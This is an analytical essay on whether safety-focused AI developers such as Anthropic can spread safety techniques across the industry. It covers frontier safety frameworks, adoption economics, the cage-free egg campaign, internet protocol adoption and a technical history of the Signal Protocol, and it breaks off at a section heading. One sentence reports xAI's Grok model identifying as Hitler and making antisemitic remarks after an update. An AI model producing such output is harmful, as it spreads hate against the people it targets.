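# Can safety-focused developers shape industry practice through techniques rather than market share?

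## What influence through a technique means

A small organisation can change how a whole industry works if larger companies take up a method it invented. The usual examples are two software nonprofits. Signal runs a messaging service whose encryption design larger messaging companies adopted, and Let's Encrypt gives websites free certificates for secure connections. Some people in artificial intelligence hope that measures to make AI systems safer will spread in the same way. Their hopes rest on safety-focused developers, which build a technology and give reducing its risks as a main reason for existing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known one in AI. The question is whether such a developer can change the practices of incumbents (established companies with a large share of their industry's users or sales) without first taking their customers.

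Influence through a technique matters most to people who think AI is dangerous and don't expect the most careful company to win. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in early 2025, argued from roughly this position in a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that too many AI companies either doubt the risks or accept them, and that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries left the field. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that the most reckless frontier company could determine the outcome whatever Anthropic did. Karnofsky agreed that this would be true "if there's no exporting", meaning getting other companies to use what Anthropic develops.

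80,000 Hours reports that outside critics worry Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by keeping up with the frontier, which cancels some or all of the good its research does. Karnofsky rejects the charge. If the critics are even partly right, though, other developers have to adopt a technique to some extent before its benefits offset the harm from racing.

As of late 2026, Anthropic is too large to be a simple case of influence without market share. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the company expects its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) to pass $65 billion this year, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects to pass $40 billion. The figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic books the full value of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI books only its own share of some of them. Even so, the two seem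 to make up most of the market for frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Anthropic's earlier record is more useful for studying influence without market share. Given how fast both companies have grown, it was a far smaller business when it published its best-known safety policy in 2023. Its present position is not secure either. Karnofsky said in 2025 that he did not know whether Anthropic would still be a frontier player in a few years.

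### Three routes to influence

A safety-focused developer can shape an industry if it outsells its rivals, if rivals copy its technique, or if governments require the technique.

A developer can sell more without anyone else's cooperation, but its safety measures then protect only its own customers. Competing for those customers also reduces the staff and money available for safety work. When Wiblin raised this with Karnofsky, he said he still had the same concern, although things had gone better than he expected.

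When rivals copy a technique, it reaches people who have never heard of its inventor. But the inventor doesn't control how rivals use it, and they can adopt only part of the design, weaken it or drop it later. Whether they keep it intact depends largely on the safety tax, which is the money, speed, product quality or staff time they give up by using it.

A legal requirement applies even to companies that don't want to follow it. Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, since only common rules would take companies out of a race. He also thinks companies are much easier to influence than legislatures, where people fight over every line of a bill. Browser makers and app stores can also force compliance, because others must follow their rules to reach users.

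In practice these routes overlap. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, which is a published policy that links dangerous AI capabilities to the safeguards they require. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union had since started to require such documents. Copying may have made the laws easier to write, and the laws may now keep companies from dropping their frameworks. This overlap makes it hard to count cases of influence, because a company that publishes a framework today could be following Anthropic or simply obeying the law.

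### Karnofsky's three ways to reduce risk

Karnofsky described three ways a frontier company (one that trains models at or near the highest current capability) can make AI safer. These ways do not match the three routes one for one.

He is most excited about influencing other companies by making safety measures cheap and passing them on. A company takes an idea that might reduce risk, tests it on its own systems, finds the many ways it breaks, and keeps fixing it until it costs little to run. Rivals then have less reason to refuse it and may feel some pressure to adopt it. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. He said it takes a good amount of effort to get such a measure working at all, and more to make it easy for other companies to adopt. He compared the process to solar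 power, where heavy early spending on research eventually produced something that could compete on its merits.

A company can also compete on responsibility. If talented engineers prefer to work for the developer they consider most careful, other developers have to improve their conduct to hire them. People in the field call this a race to the top. It can work without developers adopting any particular technique from one another, and a rival might respond with a measure Anthropic never thought of.

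The remaining way is to inform the world. A frontier developer sees how people use powerful models and how those models behave in tests, and can publish what it learns. Anthropic, for instance, built a system called Clio to study trends in the use of its models while protecting customers' privacy. Publication can do some good even if no competitor changes anything, and may give legislators a reason to act. Karnofsky believes that all three ways are easier for a company with the most powerful or most popular models, so in his view the advantage can come from capability as well as sales.

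Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, because he is married to Anthropic's president and cofounder, Daniela Amodei, and much of his own job there concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, a kind of policy he helped devise. Wiblin put the family's stake in 2025 at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions, but that estimate is now far too low. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that the seven cofounders hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. After the company listed its shares in November 2026, CBS News put each cofounder's worth at about $20 billion in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of this wealth, but Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, noted that the pledge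 is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. The cofounders also keep considerable control through a company they own, which holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), although a separate trust elects most of the board.

Karnofsky raised the marriage himself in the interview and said worries about his financial stake were legitimate. His account is good evidence of how one well-placed insider understands the plan, but much weaker evidence that the plan works.

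### Four stages of adoption

Adoption here means the use of a technique by an organisation that did not create it. The word covers very different degrees of commitment, so it helps to separate four stages:

- Announced: the organisation has said in public that it will use the technique.
- Deployed: the technique runs in at least one product that people actually use.
- On by default: users get it without having to ask for it or find a setting. For a company policy, the equivalent is that it applies to every new product unless someone makes an exception.
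- Kept over time: the technique is still there years later, after budgets, managers and competitors have changed.

A technique can reach one stage but fall far short of the next. A messaging app might offer strong encryption in a menu that few people open, and its maker could truthfully say it had deployed the technique even though most messages were sent without it.

An announcement is the weakest evidence of the four, because it takes little effort and brings immediate good publicity. Karnofsky gave an example from outside AI. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and once a few companies had agreed, many others quickly followed. He put adherence at "like 50%, maybe more", so counting promises as adoption would have overstated the result by up to a factor of two. He considers the campaign the most successful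 programme Open Philanthropy has run. The promises were still useful, because campaigners could and did hold companies to them when they fell behind.

The same caution applies to AI companies' policies. Karnofsky mentioned that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has its own frontier safety framework. In the same conversation, Wiblin recalled that an update had recently led xAI's Grok model to identify as Hitler and make antisemitic remarks. Such a framework may not cover an episode like this, but a reader who knew only that xAI had one would know very little about how carefully the company released its models.

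It is harder still for a technique to last, even at the developer that introduced it. Under Anthropic's original policy, stricter safeguards were to follow if a model passed a given level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened this policy. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry, and it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic explained that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one developer to achieve alone, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

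In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's explanation of the change on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that nobody has committed to pause under some condition if they can rewrite the condition whenever they like. Another complaint was that it was misleading to present the move away from pausing unilaterally as a natural revision of a living document. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically. He may be right, but the first objection is the one that matters for measuring adoption, because a promise that its author can revise only states what the author intends now. The revision could also influence other companies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, expresses hope that other companies will adopt Anthropic's new risk reports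 and concern that they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Copying, independent invention and common causes

Even if a rival deploys a technique, turns it on for everyone and keeps it, the originator may not have influenced that decision. The rival may have copied the technique, but its engineers may instead have faced the same problem and reached the same answer independently. Both companies may also have responded to the same law or to the same demand from large customers.

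Frontier safety frameworks show how hard these explanations are to separate. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and the timing fits. But Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that in 2023 AI companies already had some appetite for voluntary commitments that would make them look responsible, and that he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop a policy companies might accept and to promote it. If his account is right, all three developers could have been taking up an outside proposal, with Anthropic merely the quickest. Going first may still have mattered a great deal, because it showed that a serious competitor could operate under such a policy, but that is a weaker claim than saying Anthropic caused the others to act.

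In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. The method has spread throughout the AI industry. Karnofsky acknowledged that some people see this success as a sign that the method was always a commercial improvement, because it makes models more useful. If they are right, companies would have wanted it regardless of who invented it or why. The method may still have made the public safer, but we can learn little from its spread about whether companies would adopt a measure that only costs them money.

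Some evidence can help explain why a rival uses the same technique. If the rival runs the originator's code, it almost certainly didn't invent the technique independently. Engineers sometimes acknowledge where an idea came from. A company that adopted a measure well before any legislature showed interest in it was probably not trying to comply with a law. But it is still very hard to establish what the rival would have done if the originator had never existed. It might have found the same technique a year later, in which case the originator sped up its adoption by a year.

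### The technologies involved

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The sender's device scrambles the text and the recipient's device unscrambles it, using keys that the company delivering the message does not hold. Neither that company nor a thief who breaks into its servers can read the message.

A TLS certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm which website it has reached and open an encrypted connection. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Without an encrypted connection, someone who controls part of the network, such as the owner of a café's wifi, can read or alter the page on the way.

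An AI model like those behind Claude and ChatGPT consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, correcting the parameters slightly after each error. They then train it further to shape how it answers questions and carries out tasks. A safety measure can change this training, or it can work outside the finished model, as a filter on requests and answers does.

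Outsiders can see much more of the web than of AI. Anyone can connect to a website and inspect its certificate, and specialists can reverse-engineer a messaging app, but very few people outside an AI company ever watch it train a model, so the available evidence is uneven. Economic theory helps to identify when a company would benefit from copying a safety measure, but it can't establish that any company did. Case histories can show who passed a technique to whom, but they can show which conditions mattered only if failures get as much attention as successes. Measurements of adoption show how far a technique spread and whether it lasted, but usually not why. AI companies' own documents show what they intended and announced, and sometimes that they later changed their minds. Only a comparison across many developers can show whether a practice has reached the whole field or just the few companies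 that already cared about it.

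## Theory: why a competitor would copy a safety measure

A company that copies a safety measure bears the safety tax itself, but many of the people the measure protects may never become its customers. Some companies will adopt the measure anyway because their owners or staff care about the harm. Theory is more useful for studying reluctant companies, because it helps identify what would have to change before they adopted the measure.

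### A simple adoption rule

Suppose a firm adopts a measure when

b + p·s ≥ c

The firm's own benefit from the measure is b, which might include fewer embarrassing failures or a feature that customers like. The safety tax is c. The fraction of firms that have already adopted it is s, and p is the pressure the firm would face if all the others had. That pressure could come from customers, journalists, job applicants or officials who ask why the firm lags behind.

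An illustrative example has six identical firms with b = 4 and p = 12, in arbitrary units. Each firm that adopts adds 2 to the pressure on the others.

| Firms that have already adopted | b + p·s | Does the next firm adopt at c = 10? | At c = 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | No | No |
| 1 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

A firm will adopt the measure at a cost of 10 only if three others already have, but at a cost of 6 one is enough. So if the developer that invented the measure uses it whatever the cost, the other five firms will follow at a cost of 6. At a cost of 10, the inventor stays alone unless something else brings in two more firms. But if all six had already adopted at that cost, none would want to stop, because each would still get 4 from its own benefit and 10 from the pressure of the other five. The industry can therefore settle at either one adopter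 or six when the cost is 10, depending on how many firms adopt at the start.

More pressure could also allow a single adopter to start the spread, but with the cost still at 10, p would have to triple to 36, because one firm in six generates only a sixth of the full pressure. A cut in cost has its full effect even when only one firm has adopted the measure.

The rule leaves out differences between firms, and a few keen firms can be enough to spread a measure despite a high cost. At a cost of 10, if one rival had b = 8 and another b = 6, the inventor's adoption would be enough to bring in the first, the inventor and the first rival would bring in the second, and the remaining three would then follow. The rule also counts a giant and a start-up equally, treats adoption as all or nothing, and leaves out what firms expect their rivals to do next. It assumes that adoption by others always makes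 adoption more attractive, although a firm that skips a slow safety step may gain customers from the firms that take it. The rule also doesn't depend on whether the measure works, so a useless measure would spread just as well if its cost were low and people expected it.

### Lowering the safety tax

Karnofsky's plan for exporting safety measures mainly aims to reduce c, the cost to a competitor of adopting a measure. A new measure has a development cost, which somebody has to pay once, and a running cost, which every developer that uses it pays. If the originator finds out what breaks and shares the fixes, its rivals face little more than the running cost.

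Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a developer that makes good choices can get very large safety benefits while giving up very little. He cited the precedent of solar power, which subsidised research eventually made a viable competitor to coal.

The comparison fits some measures better than others. Solar panels produce electricity, which people want anyway, so they can replace coal outright once they are cheap enough. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is an addition to a product, so even if research pushes its cost towards zero, a rival has no commercial reason to install it unless it brings in customers or prevents losses. Karnofsky's other example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is closer to solar power because it made models more useful as well as better behaved.

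Someone also has to pay for the early work, which rivals can then copy for much less. Karnofsky answers that many of the best people at Anthropic joined because they wanted to do this work, so the recruitment benefit offsets part of the safety tax. He conceded that fiercer competition could eliminate the slack this creates, calling it "a very strong possibility". The argument also has to be checked for each measure, because some AI safeguards cost far more than others.

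### Outside pressure: cage-free eggs

Pressure can also come from campaigners who have no share of the market. Karnofsky's example is the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which, he says, ten protesters could be enough to make a company sign a pledge, because it wanted to avoid bad publicity. He added that this works only where a measure is cheap for the company and helps animals more than trivially. Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, wrote that advocates won pledges from over 300 US food companies between 2015 and 2017, with fewer than 50 people working on the campaign full time.

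*Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that more than 2,700 companies worldwide had made cage-free pledges and more than 1,400 had fulfilled them, which fits Karnofsky's rough adherence figure of 50%. Many of the others were not yet late, since most companies had set deadlines in 2025. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups, counts only pledges due in 2024 or earlier and found that companies had fulfilled 92% of them, up from 89% a year before (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). That count covers 1,147 companies (Food Processing, *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*).

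Neither figure weights companies by how many eggs they buy, and some of the largest buyers have fallen behind. Walmart, Kroger and Target all retreated from their pledges. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains that the advocacy groups also do the checking themselves, so those who report success often campaigned for it. The share of hens kept cage-free is a better measure of the result. Bollard and Buckland put the US share at 45% in 2025, up from about 13% a decade earlier, and BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) put it at 48% in May 2026.

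Law explains part of this change. The retailers that broke their pledges still seemed to have reached at least 25% cage-free, but Bollard and Buckland acknowledge that this may be mainly because seven states ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. Their price comparison shows how such a ban changes a retailer's incentives. Cage-free eggs cost US producers only 19 cents more per dozen, but at a Target in Chicago, the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $1.70 more than the cheapest caged dozen, which sold for $2.99. In Michigan, where shops can't sell caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Bollard and Buckland conclude that retailers probably take a larger margin on cage-free eggs wherever they can also sell cheaper ones. A retailer that keeps its pledge gives up this extra margin, so production costs alone understate the tax.

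Karnofsky does not expect the campaign to work the same way in AI, because AI companies are bigger and probably more willing to ignore protesters. He also thinks that more of the work in AI is deciding what to ask for and making it practical. A little pressure might then be enough, he thinks, because the companies already compete for staff by claiming to care about safety.

### Network effects and the first users

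A restaurant that switches to cage-free eggs gets the full effect of the switch even if no other restaurant does the same. Many security technologies, by contrast, become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call a network effect. An encrypted messaging system, for example, is useless to its first user until someone else installs it.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, used network effects to explain why internet users were so slow to adopt more secure protocols, the rules computers follow when they communicate. In their model, each user has a fixed cost of adopting and a benefit that never falls when others adopt. Users can see what others have done and face no penalty for adopting late, so each waits until the benefit exceeds the cost. If the first user would lose by adopting, nobody starts, even where a group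 would gain by adopting together. Once use passes a tipping point, adoption continues without further help.

Where the tipping point lies depends on how quickly the benefit grows. The simplest assumption, based on Metcalfe's law, is that each new user adds the same amount to everyone else's benefit. The adoption rule above treats pressure in the same way. Ozment and Schechter preferred a curve with diminishing returns, in which the benefit when a fraction x of users has adopted is

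B(x) = ln(1 + Q·x), with Q = e^M − 1

and M is the benefit when everyone has adopted. If M is 4 and the cost is 2, the straight line puts the tipping point at half of all users, but the curve puts it at about 12%. If pressure on AI companies also came mostly from the first few adopters, a safety-focused developer would need fewer early followers than the simple rule implies.

Technologies that prove who sent a message face an additional difficulty. Suppose Bob starts checking for digital signatures on his email and receives an unsigned message from Alice. It may be a forgery, or Alice may not have started signing. If Bob accepts it, his checks give him little protection. If he rejects it, he cuts himself off from everyone who hasn't adopted the system. He needs a secure way to find out whether Alice signs her messages, and in 2006 the internet had no general way to do this.

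Ozment and Schechter listed six ways to start the adoption of a technology. A government can require everyone to adopt it, or only enough users to reach the tipping point. Promoters can bundle the technology with something that early users want, persuade several organisations to move together, or pay part of the cost. They can also design it to be useful within a single organisation. Fax machines spread this way. Companies first bought them to connect their own offices.

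SSH, a protocol for securely controlling a remote computer, succeeded in the same way. It worked much like the commands it replaced, and an organisation got almost the full benefit as soon as its own staff switched. But adoption inside organisations doesn't always lead to wider use. Companies used IPsec, a set of standards for securing any internet traffic, to connect their staff to private networks, but this did little to bring it into use elsewhere.

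A requirement that covers only some sites can also fail to spread to the rest. Visa and Mastercard made online merchants use HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, but most other sites didn't follow. There were 40 million registered .com names and fewer than 300,000 of the certificates HTTPS needs. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and browsers still tried the insecure connection first. Users had to notice for themselves whether encryption was on, and most could not do so reliably.

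These examples fit the model, but Ozment and Schechter already knew how each had turned out. Their forecast for DNSSEC is a harder test of the model. DNSSEC adds signatures to the internet's address directory so computers can detect forged entries. Ozment and Schechter expected that subsidies, bundling and a requirement that US government agencies use it would bring it into wide use among those who would benefit, although they didn't say how quickly.

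Economists disagree about how often network effects prevent a better technology from winning. Ozment and Schechter cite work by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner in which identical, fully informed firms always move to a superior standard, even if an older one is already widespread. On that account, firms hold back because they are unsure what the others will do, so a credible public announcement could help by removing the doubt. Ozment and Schechter also cite Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who found little evidence that network effects cause markets to fail.

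The problem of first users is probably milder for AI, because a developer usually doesn't need its competitors to adopt a safety measure before it can use it. For example, a filter against dangerous requests works on a company's own model whether or not any rival has one, although a determined user might then try another company's model. The problem is more often that the benefit goes to the public rather than to the developer.

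### What successful protocols had in common

Thaler and Aboba (2008) reviewed eight sets of case histories in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), written for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design. They concluded that a new protocol's success depends most on whether it meets a real need and is useful to early adopters even if the rest of the internet hasn't adopted it.

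Under their strict test of a real need, every organisation that has to change something should gain from the change. Multicast, a method of sending one stream of data to many receivers across the internet, failed this test. The applications got most of the benefit, but every router on the path had to support the method, and the companies that owned those routers had no good way to charge for it. Network address translation, which lets several devices share one internet address, passed easily because a household could install it without asking anyone, including its internet provider.

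When competing protocols were about equally useful and easy to deploy, the more open one won. IPv4, which still carries much of the internet's traffic, had a rival, IPX, that was arguably better designed at first, but anyone could use IPv4's code. WAP, an early system for bringing the web to mobile phones, had no open code, required royalties on two patents and charged $27,000 to take part in maintaining it. It also gave users a poor experience, so the fees were only part of the reason it failed.

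Technical quality had little effect on early adoption. WEP, the original encryption for wifi, spread widely despite serious flaws because there was no alternative and each network's owner could turn it on independently. IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* likewise attributes protocol failures less to technical faults than to economics, poor usability and a misunderstanding of what users need. This is a problem for a safety-focused developer, because the version of a measure that spreads most easily may not protect people very well. WEP's flaws could be fixed only because the wider wifi standard left room for a replacement.

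Thaler and Aboba drew their success factors from the same cases they used to illustrate them, and they describe those cases as a sample. The factors are well-informed suggestions that still need testing on other technologies. Thaler and Aboba also warn that an average protocol may need five to ten years before anyone can call it a failure, and many AI safety measures are younger than that.

### When the companies are racing

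Internet engineers were rarely racing one another to build a technology that might transform the economy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, examines that kind of race. According to the paper, safety can require spending on testing and research, weaken performance, and lead a company not to build some products. The delay may be the largest disadvantage, if being first brings scarce talent, data and customers who find it hard to leave. When one company cuts corners to move faster, the others have a reason to do the same, and all of them can end up with riskier systems without improving their positions in the race.

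Their model compares what a company expects from being careful with what it expects from being careless. Let q be the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. If both are careful it gets W, and if it is careful alone it gets X. If it is careless alone it gets Y, and if both are careless it gets Z. It chooses to be careful when

q·W + (1 − q)·X > q·Y + (1 − q)·Z

Each of the five terms gives a way to encourage cooperation. Companies can build trust, which raises q, or increase the shared gains from safety, which raises W. They can limit the losses of a company that is careful alone (X), reduce the reward for being careless alone (Y), or make it clearer how bad it would be if everyone were careless (Z).

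In an invented example with W = 10, X = 0, Y = 7 and Z = 4, a company does better by being careful only if it is more than 57% confident that its rival will be careful too. If careful development costs 2 less, W rises to 12 and X to 2, and the threshold falls to about 29%. Lowering the cost of a safety measure can therefore partly replace trust, which is hard to build between companies that keep secrets from each other.

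A companion article, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives examples from other industries. Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a careful company had little to fear from a careless one. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by ignoring the standard, because its plugs wouldn't fit. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect one another's plants. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally rate the Institute above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and suggest that the difference may come from the Institute's agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

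The paper acknowledges that its model treats care as a yes-or-no choice and assumes that each company understands exactly what the other is doing. The argument also depends on at least a moderate advantage from being first, and the paper cites research suggesting that companies that enter a market later often do better. However, modeling only a single round probably makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

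Karnofsky doesn't think AI companies are in a race that they all wish they could leave. He told 80,000 Hours that this picture explains "almost nothing" about the problem of AI risk, because many of the companies do not want to slow down. In the terms of the model, a company that doubts the risks may not prefer W to Z, in which case greater trust would not change its behavior. Askell and colleagues propose correcting mistaken beliefs about risk, which could help with companies that doubt the danger but not with those that understand and accept it. Promises and transparency are worth much more if Askell and colleagues are right, but cheaper safety measures help in either case.

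### Conditions for testing cases

The theory and the egg campaign together suggest eight conditions to look for in a real case:

- Low cost. The adopter gives up little money, speed, product quality or staff time, and little of the profit it could have made without the measure.
- Benefit to the adopter. Each organisation that has to change something gains from the change, even if users or the public gain more.
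- Value to a lone adopter. The measure is worth having before anyone else uses it, as SSH was and signed email was not.
- Ready-made code and help. An adopter can start from working software, and can get help from people who have already dealt with the problems.
- Open licensing. No patent, fee or restrictive contract stands in the way of a competitor, which may be especially reluctant to depend on a rival's permission.
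- A gatekeeper or law. Someone who controls access to users or customers requires the measure, and can punish those who ignore it.
- Default use. People get the protection without having to choose it or check for it, unlike web users in 2006.
- Adoption that outsiders can check. Customers, campaigners and rivals can tell whether a company has done what it announced, and whether it is still doing it.

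A technique can spread without meeting all eight conditions. A strict law can force companies to accept a high cost, and WEP spread although a key part of its code was not open. Low cost and ready-made code help a company start using a technique, while outside checks and legal penalties make it harder to stop. The list would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if techniques that met most of the conditions regularly stalled while others that met very few became normal practice.

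## Case history: the Signal Protocol

Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin designed the Signal Protocol at Open Whisper Systems, the company that managed the Signal app until 2018. According to *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (Whittaker and Lund, 2023), the protocol protects billions of conversations in WhatsApp, Google Messages and other apps. Most people who rely on it have never installed Signal, which had only about 50 full-time staff in 2023.

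### How the protocol works

Two people who want to exchange encrypted messages have to agree on a secret key over a network that others may be watching. They usually do this with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each person's device creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. When each device combines its own private key with the other's public key, both get the same secret.

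In a toy version of the key exchange, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Alice picks 6 as her private key, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob picks 15, divides 5^15 by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 19. Alice then divides 19^6 by 23, Bob divides 8^15 by 23, and both get the remainder 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper who saw only 8 and 19 would have to find one of the private keys, which is easy with numbers this small but infeasible with numbers as large as those in real systems.

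A simple exchange of this kind needs both devices to be online, and phones often aren't. Signal's solution is to store some of each user's public keys, called prekeys, on a server in advance. Marlinspike and Perrin (2016), in *The X3DH Key Agreement Protocol*, set out the steps:

1. Bob's phone uploads a long-term identity key, a signed prekey that it replaces every week or month, and a batch of one-time prekeys. The original design, in Signal's *Forward Secrecy for Asynchronous Messages*, had each phone upload 100 prekeys at registration.
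2. When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone downloads his identity key, his signed prekey and a single one-time prekey, which the server then deletes. Her phone checks the signature and stops if it is wrong.
3. Her phone creates a temporary key pair and carries out four Diffie–Hellman calculations:
   - DH1 = DH(Alice's identity key, Bob's signed prekey)
   - DH2 = DH(Alice's temporary key, Bob's identity key)
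   - DH3 = DH(Alice's temporary key, Bob's signed prekey)
   - DH4 = DH(Alice's temporary key, Bob's one-time prekey)
4. Her phone mixes the four results into one shared secret, deletes the temporary private key, and sends Bob an encrypted message along with the public keys he will need.
5. When Bob's phone comes online, it repeats the calculations from its side, decrypts the message and deletes the private half of the one-time prekey.

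DH1 and DH2 tie the secret to Alice's and Bob's identities. DH3 and DH4 use keys that the phones soon delete, so someone who later steals the long-term keys can't read the first message. If Bob's one-time prekeys have run out, Alice's phone leaves out DH4, and the message stays at risk until Bob's phone deletes the older signed prekey.

The server could still give Alice a false identity key. To rule this out, she and Bob have to compare their keys without relying on the server, such as by scanning a code on each other's screens. Even highly skilled users often do this incorrectly.

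Once the phones share a secret, they could use it for every message, but anyone who copied it could then read the entire conversation. The Double Ratchet prevents this by constantly changing the keys. Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt (2025), in *The Double Ratchet Algorithm*, describe two mechanisms that work together. One gives every message its own key. Each phone holds a chain key and puts it through a one-way function, written here as KDF:

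(next chain key, message key) = KDF(current chain key)

The phone uses the message key once and deletes it together with the old chain key. Nobody can run the function backwards, so a thief who copies the current chain key can't recover the keys to earlier messages. But the thief can run it forwards and read later messages.

The other mechanism adds fresh secrets to stop this. Every message carries the sender's current Diffie–Hellman public key. When a phone receives a new one, it mixes the result of a new exchange into a separate root key:

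(new root key, new chain key) = KDF(root key, DH(own private key, other person's new public key))

It then creates a new key pair and repeats the step, which starts a new chain for the messages it will send.

Suppose a thief copies every key on Alice's phone just after she has sent Bob two messages. The thief can't read those two, because her phone has already deleted their keys. The thief can read Bob's reply, because Alice's phone decrypts it with a private key the thief copied. But when the reply arrives, her phone creates a new key pair, so a thief who can only listen in from then on can't read her next message or anything after it.

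Much of this design came from Off-the-Record Messaging (OTR), a protocol that grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, and first appeared in 2004. *Advanced cryptographic ratcheting* (moxie0, 2013), which Marlinspike published under his username on Signal's blog, says that Signal's protocol began as a derivative of OTR. OTR already changed keys during a conversation, but both people had to be online at once, a requirement that prekeys removed. OTR also kept old keys until the other side acknowledged a message, which could take days on a phone. In a mailing list post, *Pre-keying via OTR or XMPP*, Perrin explained that the new ratchet deletes them immediately after sending. OTR could not encrypt group chats, which Signal handled by sending each member a separately encrypted copy.

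The one-way chain resembles an existing protocol, SCIMP. In the same blog post, Marlinspike credited Perrin with most of the work of combining SCIMP's approach with OTR's. Companies that adopted the Signal Protocol therefore got a repaired and combined version of ideas that cryptographers had been discussing for about a decade.

### From WhatsApp to other apps

Open Whisper Systems announced a partnership with WhatsApp on 18 November 2014. AFP reported in *WhatsApp messages get end-to-end encryption* (2014) that WhatsApp had 600 million users and that Facebook had completed its purchase of the company in October for nearly $22 billion. The two teams had been working together for half a year, according to *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (moxie0, 2014). WhatsApp's Android app was carrying billions of encrypted messages a day, but support for group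 chats, photos and other kinds of phone was still to come.

The work took almost another year and a half. On 5 April 2016, moxie0 (2016) announced in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* that WhatsApp now encrypted every message and call between up-to-date apps on seven phone platforms. More than a billion people used WhatsApp each month. That week, the digital rights group EFF pointed out that hundreds of millions of them were using end-to-end encryption for the first time. They had not needed to find a setting or install anything new.

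WhatsApp also made the change hard to undo. Once the app had detected that a contact could receive encrypted messages, it would not send that person unencrypted ones, so whoever controlled the servers could not switch encryption off without changing the app.

Signal's own app has always faced the problem of first users that Ozment and Schechter described, but WhatsApp avoided it because it controlled the software at both ends of every conversation. The company could adopt the protocol on its own through a routine update. Like SSH, the protocol was fully useful inside one organisation's system even if no other organisation adopted it.

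Google's messaging app Allo and Facebook Messenger added the protocol in 2016, but users had to turn it on. Messenger did not start making it the default until 2023. In the meantime, Messenger's owner, Meta (formerly Facebook), could still read ordinary conversations and had to hand them over when the law required it. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) gives the example of a Nebraska mother sent to prison for helping her daughter end a pregnancy. Unencrypted Messenger messages were key evidence against them both.

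| Product | First deployed | On by default? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2014, on Android | Yes, on all platforms by April 2016 | Meta prefers the protocol for outside apps that connect to WhatsApp |
| Google Allo | 2016 | No | Google closed the app in 2019 |
| Facebook Messenger | 2016 | From 2023 | A Nevada court refused in 2024 to block it for minors while a case continued |
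| Google Messages | 2020, between Android phones | Yes, if both people use the app's chat features | Google added a newer protocol, MLS |

Meta and Google own all four products, so the four adoptions were not independent decisions. A company that adopts the protocol in one product may also still drop encryption in another, as Meta did when it withdrew the optional encryption it once offered on Instagram.

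WhatsApp's size now helps spread the protocol further. When Meta set terms for outside apps that want to exchange messages with WhatsApp and Messenger, it said it preferred them to use the Signal Protocol, which Meta did not invent. The Freedom of the Press Foundation explained that these apps can use another protocol if they show that it offers the same security.

### Why Messenger did not write its own encryption

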